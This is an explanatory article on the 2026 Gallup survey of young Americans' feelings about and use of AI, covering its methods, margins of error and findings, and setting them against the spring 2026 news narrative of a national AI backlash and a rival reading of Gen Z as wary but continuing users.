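# The 2026 Gallup Gen Z survey and the "AI backlash" news story of spring 2026

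## What Gallup asked young Americans and what they answered

Generation Z, or Gen Z, usually means people born from 1997 to 2012. The polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation have surveyed its American members since 2023 in a series called Voices of Gen Z, and in early 2026 they devoted one of these surveys to artificial intelligence. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 and published the results on April 9. More of them felt angry about AI than in a similar survey a year before, and far fewer felt excited or hopeful, although about half still used it every week. By mid-May, journalists and commentators were citing these figures as evidence of a broad American backlash against AI. Others thought the figures showed that Gen Z was wary of AI but kept using it.

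### The sponsors and the sample

The Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures commissioned the survey, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The 74 is a nonprofit education news site and discloses that it receives funding from the foundation. Descendants of Sam and Helen Walton, the family behind Walmart, lead the foundation, and education is one of its three fields of work. GSV Ventures invests in education technology. According to its web page *GSV Impact*, it has 82 companies in its portfolio, and its investment themes include AI for teaching and learning.

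Both sponsors therefore have an interest in how schools adopt AI, and GSV's is financial. It is not obvious which findings that interest would favor. An investor in classroom AI gains little from headlines about angry teenagers, but it may gain from Gallup's advice, at the end of the full survey report, *The AI Paradox* (2026), that schools and employers offer more structured practice with AI.

Gallup ran the survey on the web from February 24 to March 4, 2026, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The 877 respondents aged 18 to 29 were members of the Gallup Panel, a standing group of adults who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. Gallup reached the other 695, aged 14 to 18, through their parents, who were panel members and had reported a child of 18 or younger at home. Many results cover only pupils, the 656 respondents still enrolled in K-12 school (kindergarten to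 twelfth grade). Gallup generally refers to the other 916, who had left school, as Gen Z adults.

The Gallup Panel is a probability panel, which means that Gallup invites people at random, from postal addresses and telephone numbers, and nobody can join without an invitation. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, often for small rewards, and the pollster then selects and weights them to resemble the population in age, sex, race and other traits. With random selection, the pollster knows each person's chance of being selected, which the usual calculations of statistical error require. Gallup has also found in its own experiments that opt-in respondents are more likely to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which matters here because many of this survey's questions ask for agreement or disagreement.

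Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but most decline, so those who answer may not be representative. Gallup (2022) reported that about 10% of invited people typically join the panel and about 40% of members complete an ordinary one-week survey of adults. At those rates, roughly 4% of the people invited end up in a given survey. These figures describe the whole panel four years before the Gen Z survey, but Gallup also noted that members under 30 drop out more often than most. To compensate, Gallup weights the responses, counting some people more heavily than others until the sample matches census figures on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Weighting cannot correct for differences that these traits do not capture, such as a greater liking for online questionnaires.

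### The 2025 baseline

Every claim about change is based on a comparison with a survey that Gallup conducted from March 6 to 13, 2025, and described in *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*. The sponsors, panel, web format and season were the same, and Gallup again reached the younger respondents through adult panel members. The 2025 sample was more than twice as large, with 3,465 people, and covered a different age range, 13 to 28.

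The age range shifted because Gen Z is defined by birth year. People born from 1997 to 2012 were 13 to 28 in early 2025 and 14 to 29 a year later, so Gallup compared the same generation a year apart, not people of the same age. The changes it published are differences between the overall results of the two surveys, and it did not track changes in the same individuals.

Some averages could change between surveys just because Gen Z is a year older. *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), Gallup's press release for that year's survey, reported that 53% of Gen Z adults felt anxious about AI, compared with 21% of those of school age. If one of the generation's sixteen birth years leaves school and becomes as anxious as the adults, the figure for the whole generation rises by about two points, even if the rates for the two groups stay the same. That is small compared with the largest shifts in the 2026 survey,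 but about the size of the smallest ones.

### Margins, points and bases

A different random sample would have given slightly different percentages, and the margin of error describes how large such differences usually are. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the example of a poll in which 58% approve of a governor, with a margin of three points either way. The true figure then probably lies between 55% and 61%. Pollsters normally set the margin so that this kind of range contains the true figure in 95 samples out of 100.

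For the whole 2026 sample Gallup gives a margin of 3.6 percentage points. If 31% of respondents say that AI makes them angry, the share among all Americans of that age probably lies between about 27% and 35%. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters usually report that widest value. With 1,572 respondents the formula yields about 2.5 points. Gallup's figure is larger because weighting costs precision: when some answers count for more than others, the sample behaves like a smaller one, a loss that statisticians call the design effect. Working backward from 3.6 points, the 1,572 weighted respondents carry about as much information as 740 people in a simple random sample.

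Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Gallup gives 5.4 points for pupils and 4.6 for those who have left school, and warns that the margins for other subgroups are higher. The 2025 survey, which had a larger sample, had a margin of 2.4 points overall and 3.3 for pupils. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a change between two surveys has its own margin, because chance affects both results. None of these margins covers other kinds of error, such as those caused by question wording.

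Gallup reports changes in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Excitement about AI fell from 36% to 22%, a drop of 14 points, or 39% of its starting level.

Some of the survey's best-known figures describe only employed Gen Zers or only pupils, so the 3.6-point margin of error does not apply to them.

### How AI makes them feel

Gallup asked respondents whether they agreed with each of several endings to the sentence "Artificial intelligence makes me ...". The possible answers were strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree and strongly disagree. The published percentages are the share of all respondents who agreed or strongly agreed.

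| Artificial intelligence makes me ... | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| curious | – | 49% | new in 2026 |
| anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 |
| angry | 22% | 31% | +9 |
| excited | 36% | 22% | −14 |
| hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 |

In an interview with Walsh (2026), in *Frustration, Skepticism*, Zach Hrynowski, a lead author of the report, described the change as a reversal of rank. In 2025 anxiety was the most common feeling, followed by excitement and hope, but in 2026 both anxiety and anger ranked above excitement and hope. His ranking covers only the four feelings that Gallup measured in both years. It excludes curiosity, the most common answer in 2026, and without an earlier figure it is impossible to tell whether young people have become more or less curious about AI.

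Gallup asked about each feeling separately, so a respondent could agree with several or none, and the percentages cannot be added up into a total for "negative" young people. Gallup calculated that in 2025, 26% reported only excitement or hope, 30% reported only anxiety or anger, 17% reported at least one feeling of each kind, and 27% agreed with none of the four. The 69% who did not agree in 2026 that AI makes them angry were not necessarily content with it, since some of them chose the neutral middle answer.

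The wording limits what can be concluded from the answers in two ways. Gallup defined its subject as generative AI, which produces text, ideas or images on request, but the sentence that respondents completed mentions only "artificial intelligence", which may also bring to mind AI in social media feeds or in hiring. The sentence also leaves out the reason for the feeling, so a teenager who is angry because a classmate cheats and a graduate who is angry about a lost job offer would give the same answer.

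The averages also don't show that people who use AI every day are much more positive than those who never use it.

### How often they use it

Gallup asked, "In your daily life, how often, if at all, do you use artificial intelligence?" In 2026, 22% answered daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly, 20% once every few months, and 19% never. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The share who used AI at least weekly was 51%, compared with 47% in 2025.

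Gallup treats those two figures as statistically similar and calls use steady. The sponsors' press release, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), describes the same four-point rise as growth that has "slowed to a crawl". Both descriptions fit the figures, which do not show a fall in use.

Among pupils, 56% used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of those who had left school. Six in ten Asian respondents used it that often, as did 57% of Black, 52% of Hispanic and 47% of White respondents. Men and women differed little, at 54% and 50%. Pupils whose parents used AI often were more likely to use it often themselves.

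### Work, learning and school

Outside the questions about feelings, Gallup asked what respondents expected AI to do for them or to them. The main results from both years are these, with the base of each:

| Answer | Base | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools can help them work faster | all respondents | 66% | 56% |
| AI tools can help them learn faster | all respondents | 53% | 46% |
| AI will help them find accurate information | all respondents | 43% | 37% |
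| AI will help them come up with new ideas | all respondents | 42% | 31% |
| AI will hurt their ability to think carefully | all respondents | 49% | 42% |
| The risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits | employed Gen Zers | 37% | 48% |
| They trust work done without AI the most | employed Gen Zers | 64% | 69% |
| They will need AI skills for study after high school | pupils | 47% | 52% |
| They will know how to use AI after high school | pupils | 44% | 56% |
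| Their school has rules on AI | pupils | 51% | 74% |

Respondents were less confident than in 2025 about several of AI's benefits, though a majority still expected it to speed up their work. However, fewer expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information, and slightly more expected it to help (25%, up from 22%). Gallup describes concern on this point as not significantly different from the year before, although the share expecting harm fell by seven points. The share who believed AI speeds up learning fell by the same amount, and Gallup reports that change as a decline.

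Gallup also asked how likely it was that AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would make learning more difficult in the future. Of all respondents, 34% said this was very likely and 46% somewhat likely, which add up to the 80% in the sponsors' press release. K-12 Dive (2026) reported that the combined share was 74% among pupils and 83% among Gen Z adults. Because the question covered only AI designed mainly for speed, people who think well of AI tutors could still answer that harm to learning was likely.

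When asked about AI at work, 48% of employed Gen Zers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 15% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 37% considered the two about equal. According to the 2026 report, the share who saw greater risks had risen 11 points from 37% a year earlier, while the share who saw greater benefits had fallen from 20%.

The 2025 report gives the earlier figure as 36%, as does the Walton Family Foundation's public summary, *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026). There is a similar one-point discrepancy in the share of pupils who expected to need AI in their careers, which is 44% in the 2025 report but 45% where the 2026 report cites the 2025 result. Rounding or a recalculation could explain these differences, which don't change the substance of the findings.

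The work question, as printed in 2025, asked for opinions about AI "in the workplace", while the answers in the 2026 version refer to AI "in the workforce". "Workplace" suggests the tools a person uses at work, but "workforce" may make people think of the number of jobs, so some respondents may have weighed the risks differently. The published results don't show how much of the 11-point change, if any, is due to the wording.

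Gallup also asked employed respondents which work they would trust more. In 2026, 69% chose work done by a person without AI, and 28% chose work done by a person with AI's help. Only 3% chose work done by AI alone, the same share as in 2025. Fewer than one in five of those surveyed would choose AI over a human for tutoring, financial advice or customer service.

However, 56% of pupils agreed with the statement "I will know how to use AI in my daily life" when asked about the time after graduation, up 12 points from 2025. Age may explain some of the rise, since the 2025 survey included 13-year-olds and the 2026 pupils were on average closer to graduation. Gallup suggests changes in schools as another cause. Nearly three-quarters of pupils said their school had rules on AI, and 65% of those pupils said they were allowed to use AI for schoolwork, up from 55%. The share of pupils with access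 to AI tools on school computers rose from 36% to 49%, although only 28% said their school provided such tools for schoolwork.

In 2026, 41% of pupils thought that all or most of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they were not supposed to, up from 32% in 2025. Hrynowski told Walsh that Gallup asked about classmates because pupils may be unwilling to admit to breaking the rules themselves. The answers therefore measure what pupils believe about one another, and actual cheating may be more or less common than they think.

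## The case that a national backlash is under way

According to the backlash reading, the Gallup survey and other polls show a broad public turn against AI that could hold the industry back. The articles that express this view include news reports and opinion columns, and most appeared within six weeks of the survey's publication. Several rewrite another outlet's reporting, so the evidence behind them is narrower than the number of headlines suggests.

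### April: from a generation to a country

The first strong wording came from the Walton Family Foundation, a sponsor of the survey, which put "resentment" in the headline of its April 9 press release and wrote that 31% of Gen Z felt "outright anger" toward AI. Respondents had used neither phrase and had only agreed that AI made them angry. Further down, the release quotes Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, who said that Gen Z "isn't rejecting AI outright" but is reassessing its role. The release contains no claims about older Americans or the future of the AI industry.

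The news site Axios covered the survey the same day in a fairly restrained article, *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). The article noted that use had held steady despite the change in mood, which Hrynowski took as "reticent acceptance that this technology is here to stay". Breitbart, a right-wing news site, also ran a story on April 9.

On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan that day. Three days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data center, one of the large computing facilities that AI companies depend on. Neither attack had any known connection with the survey, but writers soon mentioned the attacks and the survey together.

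On April 15, the technology news site Futurism published *Usually, Young People Embrace New Technology*, which starts from the idea that young people decide which products succeed. They took up the Walkman and the iPhone, and they ignored Microsoft's Zune music player and the social network Google+, which failed. The article therefore calls a generation that is souring on AI "a major headwind for the tech industry". It also presents the attack on Altman's home as a "particularly grim glimpse" of what lies ahead, because the suspect had reportedly written about AI's risk to humanity, "dovetailing" with Gallup's findings. That link is weak, because the findings Futurism lists concern jobs and learning, and one man's alleged act doesn't show how his generation feels. Despite its alarm, the article describes young people as "deeply ambivalent" about AI.

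A day later the business magazine Fortune published a different argument from the same numbers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn’t irrational*, read the survey as a verdict on colleges that discouraged AI, employers that stopped hiring juniors and a government that had no plan for retraining workers. He pointed out that the decline extended to people who use AI every day, whose excitement fell by 18 points and whose hopefulness fell by 11. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the backlash reading, since it is hard to put those drops down to unfamiliarity. (Daily users were still more positive than other people, a fact that his summary, "the more young people engage with the technology, the worse they feel about it", leaves out.)

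Both articles also cited a second survey, in which 44% of Gen Z workers said they had sabotaged their employer's AI plans. The survey came from a research firm and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Its definition of sabotage was broad and, as Futurism later explained, included typing confidential company information into a chatbot, which is careless use of AI rather than a refusal to use it.

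On April 23, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) extended the story from Gen Z to the country as a whole. It cited Gallup's 22% figure for excitement among Gen Z in the same sentence as a Pew Research Center finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. It also reported that local opponents and other obstacles had blocked or delayed 48 data center projects in 2025, that Maine had moved toward a statewide ban, and that voters in a Missouri town had removed half of their city council over a $6 billion project. The article suggested that AI companies might regret their indifference once they sold shares to the public and had to win over people who disliked their products.

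By April 25 the left-leaning magazine The New Republic had gone further, concluding that the evidence pointed to "a rapidly growing populist backlash". Its article *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* opens with the attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes. It then cites a Stanford University report in which 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to be good for jobs, followed by Gallup's figures for excitement and anger.

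The word "populist" came from the technology journalist Jasmine Sun. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) had argued on April 14 that AI was gaining importance among American voters faster than any other issue. She predicted that most people who fight over AI from now on will care less about the technology itself than about how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims. In the definition The New Republic quotes, AI populists see the technology as "an elite political project to be resisted". Someone could accept this claim about who holds power and still use a chatbot every day.

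A New York Times news report from late April, reposted in part by the New York University news site IFP (2026), described similar concerns among critics of AI in both parties. They worried that the money would go to Silicon Valley's richest people while everyone else bore the costs. Many said they were not Luddites, and they wanted regulation, or at least a debate before AI became entrenched.

Futurism published another article about young people on May 1, this time with stronger language. In *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, Tangermann wrote of "a growing rebellion". He drew most of his material from a report in The Verge, another technology site, and added Gallup's finding that 18% felt hopeful about AI, the sabotage figure and an editorial from the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper. One of The Verge's interviewees, who had left a Silicon Valley job for ethical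 reasons, said that nearly everyone in her immediate peer group avoided AI and actively opposed it. Her circle was unusual, given that half of Gallup's respondents used AI at least weekly.

On May 8, David Wallace-Wells wrote about AI populism in the New York Times. The story's best-known scene took place that evening at a graduation ceremony in Florida.

### The booed speeches

Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the Orlando property company Tavistock Development, called the rise of AI "the next Industrial Revolution" in a speech to University of Central Florida graduates. The crowd booed loudly, and the video spread widely. Currier (2026), a copyright blogger who quotes the New York Post's report, identifies the audience as communication and media graduates, while Fortune described them as arts and humanities graduates. Either way, many of them were about to look for work in fields where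 AI can already produce text and images.

A week later, on May 15, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was also booed at the University of Arizona. *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate into an economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling the students that he understood their fear "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating". The boos grew loud when he said that the students would help shape artificial intelligence. He talked over the boos and urged the students to accept a seat on the rocket ship without asking which seat.

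Schmidt's case is less clear than Caulfield's, because some of the crowd objected to him before he mentioned AI. According to *If you're giving a commencement speech in 2026, maybe don't mention AI* (2026), student groups had asked the university to drop him over a former partner's lawsuit accusing him of sexual assault, which he denies, and local reporters heard boos before he reached the stage. A graduate told Fortune (2026) that people nearby had shouted about his name appearing in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which does not in itself imply wrongdoing. The graduate also complained that the speech felt like a long advertisement for Gemini, Google's AI model. No one can tell from a recording how much of the noise was about AI and how much was about Schmidt.

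Reporters soon had more examples. Students at Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta when he told them that AI was a tool and they should make it work for them. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes a ceremony at Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, where an AI system reading out graduates' names got some wrong and skipped others. The audience booed when the college's president explained what was happening. Those graduates had a specific grievance, since the errors had just spoiled their ceremony. Lichtenberg's list also includes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom students at New York University jeered, although Lichtenberg acknowledged that they objected mostly to Haidt's politics.

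Not every speaker who discussed AI had trouble. *If you're giving a commencement speech in 2026* cites the counterexample of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who spoke at Carnegie Mellon University, a school known for computer science. Reporters are also more likely to cover ceremonies where something went wrong, and nobody has published a count of the speeches that praised AI and drew applause or silence.

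The boos show how strongly some graduates felt. A survey respondent who picks "agree" reveals little about how much they care, but a few thousand people who interrupt their own graduation evidently care a good deal. The boos do not show what share of graduates felt that way, which is why journalists found the Gallup survey useful.

### "An AI hate wave is here"

Madison Mills brought this evidence together in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published on May 17. The article begins, "If AI were a candidate for political office ..." Mills then describes Caulfield's speech and comments that Caulfield could have avoided the jeers by checking the polls, since only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 feel hopeful about AI.

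This is the only Gallup result in the article. Mills uses it to explain the boos, presenting the graduates in Orlando as typical of their age group. Mills chose a measure of how few people feel hopeful rather than the 31% who feel angry. Anger is closer to what "hate" means, but only a minority feel it.

Mills then extends her claim from young people to the whole country, writing that "the disdain spans generations and political parties". She cites a poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov in which more than 70% of Americans, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, said that AI was advancing too quickly. She also cites other YouGov results that show negative views of AI rising from 34% to just over half in three years. Thinking that AI is advancing too quickly is not quite the same as disdaining it, but the agreement between the parties is striking given how little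 they agree on.

Mills adds from her own reporting that executives at several leading AI companies had earlier told Axios that the negative opinions surprised them. Rahul Vohra, who runs an email company that sells an AI assistant, said, "We don't really see that." These remarks support the argument because, if the people in charge have not noticed the hostility, they are unlikely to be doing much to reduce it.

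The article also reports that, according to the data service Heatmap Pro, developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 as communities resisted them. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public pushback "a binding constraint" on construction, and the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were hurting investors' confidence. AI companies need data centers to train their models and answer users' questions, so limits on construction eventually restrict what those companies can do.

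Mills first presents this last claim as something already happening and later as a risk. Early on, the backlash is "already showing signs of slowing the industry". Later, it "could become a financial liability" if it keeps restricting access to computing power, and by the end it "threatens to inhibit" the industry's growth.

In a short passage near the end, labeled "Reality check", Mills writes that AI has been around for years and that some form of it is bound to be central to American life. She quotes the head of an AI company who agrees but thinks people can still choose what kind of AI they get. She also cites Stanford data showing that the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Mills doesn't withdraw any of her earlier claims, but the passage suggests that the backlash could slow or shape AI rather than stop it, and it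 makes the hostility look more American than universal.

Axios sent a revised version to newsletter subscribers the next morning. Axios' *AI+* (2026) adds Schmidt's speech, drops the YouGov trend, and applies the line about checking the polls to both speakers. Breitbart published its own version of the story that day, May 18, and began its headline with the Gallup figure, which Mills had used to explain one crowd's behavior.

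### The following days

Other outlets condensed the story further. On May 18 the news site Semafor reported in a single sentence that 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, more than half have negative views of it and 18% of young people feel hopeful, the same three figures Mills had used. A longer news story, which the blog plawiuk (2026) reposted, then repeated them as "opinion polling cited by the Semafor news outlet". That story did not mention that Gallup had conducted the youth survey or that the other figures came from different polls with different questions.

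Dupré's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, published in Futurism that day, was based on Mills's interviews with executives. Dupré set them alongside public remarks by Huang, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had each expressed hurt or puzzlement at the public's coolness toward AI. She also cited another result from the Economist/YouGov poll, in which about 64% of Americans thought the general population was unlikely to benefit economically from AI.

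Michelle Goldberg's New York Times column, *The Generation That Grew Up With A.I. Hates It* (Goldberg, 2026), also appeared on May 18. It starts with the boos in Arizona and Florida, where someone in the audience shouted "A.I. sucks!", and Goldberg sees evidence of "a ferocious backlash" everywhere. Her evidence includes Gallup's 18% and its finding that almost half see more risk than benefit, though that finding applies only to employed Gen Zers. She also mentions politicians of the left and right who want to halt data center construction, the comedy series *Hacks*, whose current season treats AI as a villain, and the attack on Altman's home. Finally, she cites a poll her newspaper released that day, in which 47% of voters under 30 called AI "mostly bad", a larger share than in any other age group.

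Goldberg spends much of the column arguing that Americans feel this way for political reasons. Workers in the Nordic countries often have a formal say in how employers introduce AI, and Japan encourages companies to use it alongside workers. Americans have few such protections and little faith in their government's ability to regulate the technology, so a speaker who promises that AI will change everything sounds threatening to them.

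The Wall Street Journal published the most substantial reporting in the same few days. *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (Ramkumar, Blunt and Ellis, 2026) opens with the booing of Schmidt but does not cite the Gallup survey. The reporters interviewed Indianapolis councilman Gibson and a Detroit muralist who had written to regulators to oppose a data center. They also attended an industry conference in Washington where one executive called opponents "cave people". The pollster Gregory Ferenstein told them he didn't think he had "ever seen something intensify this quickly". According to groups that oppose data centers, about 360,000 Americans had joined Facebook groups opposing the centers, roughly four times as many as in December.

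The Journal included some evidence against a simple story of revolt. The research firm Blue Rose found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other political issue it tracked, but that voters still cared more about the economy, immigration and foreign policy. In Ferenstein's own poll, about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats wanted America to accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% of Republicans who told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast, and it suggests that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

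Other sites tended to drop such qualifications when they rewrote the report. The Journal had written that local opposition blocked or delayed projects valued at $156 billion in 2025. Entrepreneur described this in its headline as a $156 billion cost to the industry, though the total included projects that were only delayed. Raw Story added a claim of panic in its headline, *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*.

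Commentators across the political spectrum agreed that AI had become unpopular. On May 19 the conservative site PJ Media (2026) described politicians lining up to exploit the public's dislike of AI, and called the technology "decidedly unpopular". Fortune (2026) argued on May 20 that adults had imposed AI on the young, who prefer to discover new technology for themselves. It cited Gallup's finding that school rules on AI had become more common, although such rules can restrict AI as well as require it.

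### The argument in steps

Read together, these articles make an argument of five steps, though few of them contain the whole of it:

1. Young Americans are hostile to AI.
2. So are majorities of the wider public, in both parties.
3. People act on this hostility, in graduation halls, at elections and occasionally through violence.
4. Their opposition stops data centers or makes them slower and more expensive to build.
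5. AI companies that cannot get enough computing power grow more slowly.

The table shows which of these claims six of the main articles make.

| Article | The young are hostile | The wider public is too | Public acts show it | It obstructs data centers | It can slow the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism, April 15 (commentary) | yes | no | the attack on Altman's home | no | yes, by costing it customers |
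| Axios, April 23 (news analysis) | yes | yes | a local election | yes | as a risk |
| The New Republic, April (opinion) | yes | yes | two attacks | yes | no |
| Axios, May 17 (news analysis) | yes | yes | boos | yes | yes |
| Goldberg, May 18 (opinion) | yes | yes | boos, the attack on Altman's home | no | no |
| Ramkumar, Blunt and Ellis, May (reporting) | only through the boos | yes | boos, elections, protests, attacks | yes | yes |

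The Gallup survey supports the first claim and has no direct bearing on the rest. The Journal's account rests on other polls, local elections and canceled projects, so it could hold even if the survey were unreliable. Even if every figure in the survey is accurate, a few thousand people at a zoning hearing may not be able to hold back some of the richest companies in the world.

Some time after the graduation season, the economist Paul Krugman asked in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* whether the people booing were "a vocal but unrepresentative minority." He answered no, citing a Pew survey which found that Americans expect, by a wide margin, that AI will harm society and, by a smaller margin, that it will harm them personally. Polls like this give writers grounds to treat a booing crowd as a sign of wider public hostility to AI.

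The elections are the strongest evidence among the public acts. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four city council members a week after those members approved a $6 billion data center. Graduates risk nothing by booing, and very few people committed the violence, but the Festus result required a majority of those who voted, and it gave officials elsewhere a reason to refuse the next project. However, residents who vote against a data center may be thinking of their electricity bills or the view from their homes, and have no particular opinion about chatbots.

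The writers differ most over how hostility would hurt the industry. Futurism expected the industry to lose customers, as the makers of the Zune did. Axios mentioned customers in April, but by May it focused mostly on resistance to data center construction. A town can block a data center while its residents keep using chatbots, so this argument is compatible with the steady use that Gallup found.

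Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on August 19, gives the outlet's fullest version of the construction argument. In this account, voters revolt against data centers over electricity bills, water use and fear for their jobs. Democrats then compete to impose the toughest restrictions, and Republicans, who have seen their candidates suffer in places like Ohio, back away from an industry they used to champion. Fewer data centers get built, and AI companies run short of the computing power they need to improve their models. Axios called this the industry's "nightmare" and reported that it was "already taking shape". The main addition since May is the competition between the parties, which could turn local opposition into state or national policy. The executives had seemed surprised in May to hear that people disliked AI. By August, according to Axios, they were in "full panic mode"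 and could not find a message that would change opinion fast enough.

That search for a message follows from Mills's view in May that the trouble was "a serious PR problem". But Lila Shroff, in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), had already argued on May 13 that an industry hoping to calm people with better messaging had misunderstood them. She quoted Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, who said that what technology has done over the past 20 years makes many Americans doubt they will be among the winners.

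Goldberg is certain that Americans have turned against AI, but she does not think the industry has much to fear from them yet. Its leaders are rich and politically connected, and they spend heavily on lobbying and election campaigns. She argues that if public opinion constrained them, they would be more reluctant to announce that their products will cause mass unemployment.

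## The case that young people are wary users, not rebels

Gallup drew a milder conclusion from its survey than many writers who cited it. Its full report described Gen Z as "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it", and applied that description even to daily users. Those who interpret the survey as showing ambivalence say young Americans have lost much of their enthusiasm and some are angry, but they keep using AI because they find it useful or expect to need it.

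Most of the first news reports, including the one in Axios, took the same view. *Gen Z's love-hate relationship with AI* (Hart, 2026), in The Verge, called young people disillusioned, "just not enough to stop using it". But *Gen Z Is Using A.I., but Doesn't Feel Great About It* (Holtermann, 2026), in The New York Times, said that Americans' animosity toward AI extended to a younger generation. On the ambivalence reading, that hostility exists but is only part of how young people feel about AI, and it doesn't amount to a revolt.

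Ryan Guckian, a software tester in Detroit, told Holtermann that he used ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as searching through code and thinking of recipes for an anniversary dinner. Holtermann also interviewed Abigail Hackett, a 27-year-old tourism worker in Alaska who took part in the survey. She said some AI tools saved her time at work, but she hesitated to let AI draft her messages to other people because she wanted to keep that part of life human. A survey that asks how "artificial intelligence" makes people feel can't easily record a view like Hackett's, which depends on the task.

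### "Reticent acceptance"

The main evidence for this reading is that young people's use of AI held steady while their feelings about it grew more negative. The share who never use AI was 19% in 2026, compared with 21% the year before, so there is no sign of people giving it up in large numbers. Gallup's Hrynowski, who spoke of "reticent acceptance" to Axios, explained more fully to Walsh that schools and workplaces are adopting AI, so students who feel nervous or even angry about it still conclude that they have to know how it works.

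Steady use can also be read as a bad sign for the industry. Gallup compared it with other research, which found that workers' access to AI grew by 50% in 2025 and the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. Hrynowski told Holtermann that young people were not using AI more often even though more of them had access to it. They may be reluctant, or most of those who find AI useful every week may already have been using it that often. The survey question also measures only how often people use AI, so someone who went from one quick question a day to three hours a day would have given the same answer both times.

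Holtermann took curiosity, the most common of the five feelings, as a sign that attitudes might still change. Curiosity is weak evidence of approval, since people can be curious about something that frightens them, but it does suggest that many young people have not made up their minds. Even among those who never use AI, 28% said it made them curious.

### Daily users and people who never use AI

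Feelings differ enormously with use. These are the 2026 percentages who agreed that AI made them feel each way:

| Feeling | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Each group has only about 300 to 350 respondents, but gaps of 30 or 40 points are far too large to be chance.

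Roughly two-thirds of angry young people use AI at least occasionally. Non-users are 19% of Gen Z and 59% of them are angry, so angry non-users make up about 11% of the generation. Angry daily users make up about 4%. The other 16 points of the 31% of Gen Z who are angry come from people who use AI weekly, monthly or every few months.

The angry non-users, about one in nine of Gen Z, are the closest group in the survey to rebels. Some young people refuse AI on principle. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, Stewart and Tanner (2026) described a "vocal subset" who call AI embarrassing or treat its use as a warning sign about a person. The Week's *Why Gen Z is leading the charge against AI* cited a survey by the research firm Numerator in which 57% of Gen Z non-users were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomer non-users.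 These people may be hard to win over, but most of their generation does not behave like them.

The gap in the table could appear because using AI makes people like it, or because liking AI leads people to use it. Someone who finds AI-generated pictures repulsive, for example, is unlikely to use a chatbot every day. Gallup came close to the first explanation when it wrote of a strong relationship between "familiarity" and favorable views. In its 2025 report, it acknowledged a similar uncertainty about AI's benefits, since people might use AI more because they expect it to help them, or might notice the help only after using it.

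Some other factor could also lead people both to use AI and to like it. Pupils whose parents often use AI may pick up their parents' opinions along with the habit. In 2025, Gallup found that men, school pupils, and Asian and Black respondents used AI more than others and were also more likely to feel excited than anxious about it. A person's field probably matters too, since a computer science student has more reasons than an aspiring illustrator to use AI and to welcome it.

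Daily users could also look fairly content even if daily use had put many people off, because those who get fed up and quit are no longer counted as daily users. Their anger counts toward another group's average instead. Researchers can't separate these explanations with Gallup's data, because Gallup neither followed the same people over time nor randomly assigned some of them to use AI more.

Hrynowski told Walsh that pupils become less anxious and angry, and more excited and hopeful, when a trusted adult such as a teacher shows them a good way to learn with AI. That may well be right, but schools where teachers do this could also differ in other ways, including how much their pupils liked AI to begin with.

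Daily users have become less enthusiastic about AI since 2025, which counts against the idea that young people will warm to it as they use it more. The share who felt excited fell from about 62% to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from about 49% to 38%. New daily users may explain part of the fall, because daily users grew from 19% to 22% of Gen Z and the newcomers may have been less keen. But even if every earlier daily user had stayed and felt the same, and no newcomer was excited, the excited share would have fallen only to about 54%. It fell ten points further, so unless sampling error accounts for the rest, some excited daily users either became less excited or stopped using AI daily.

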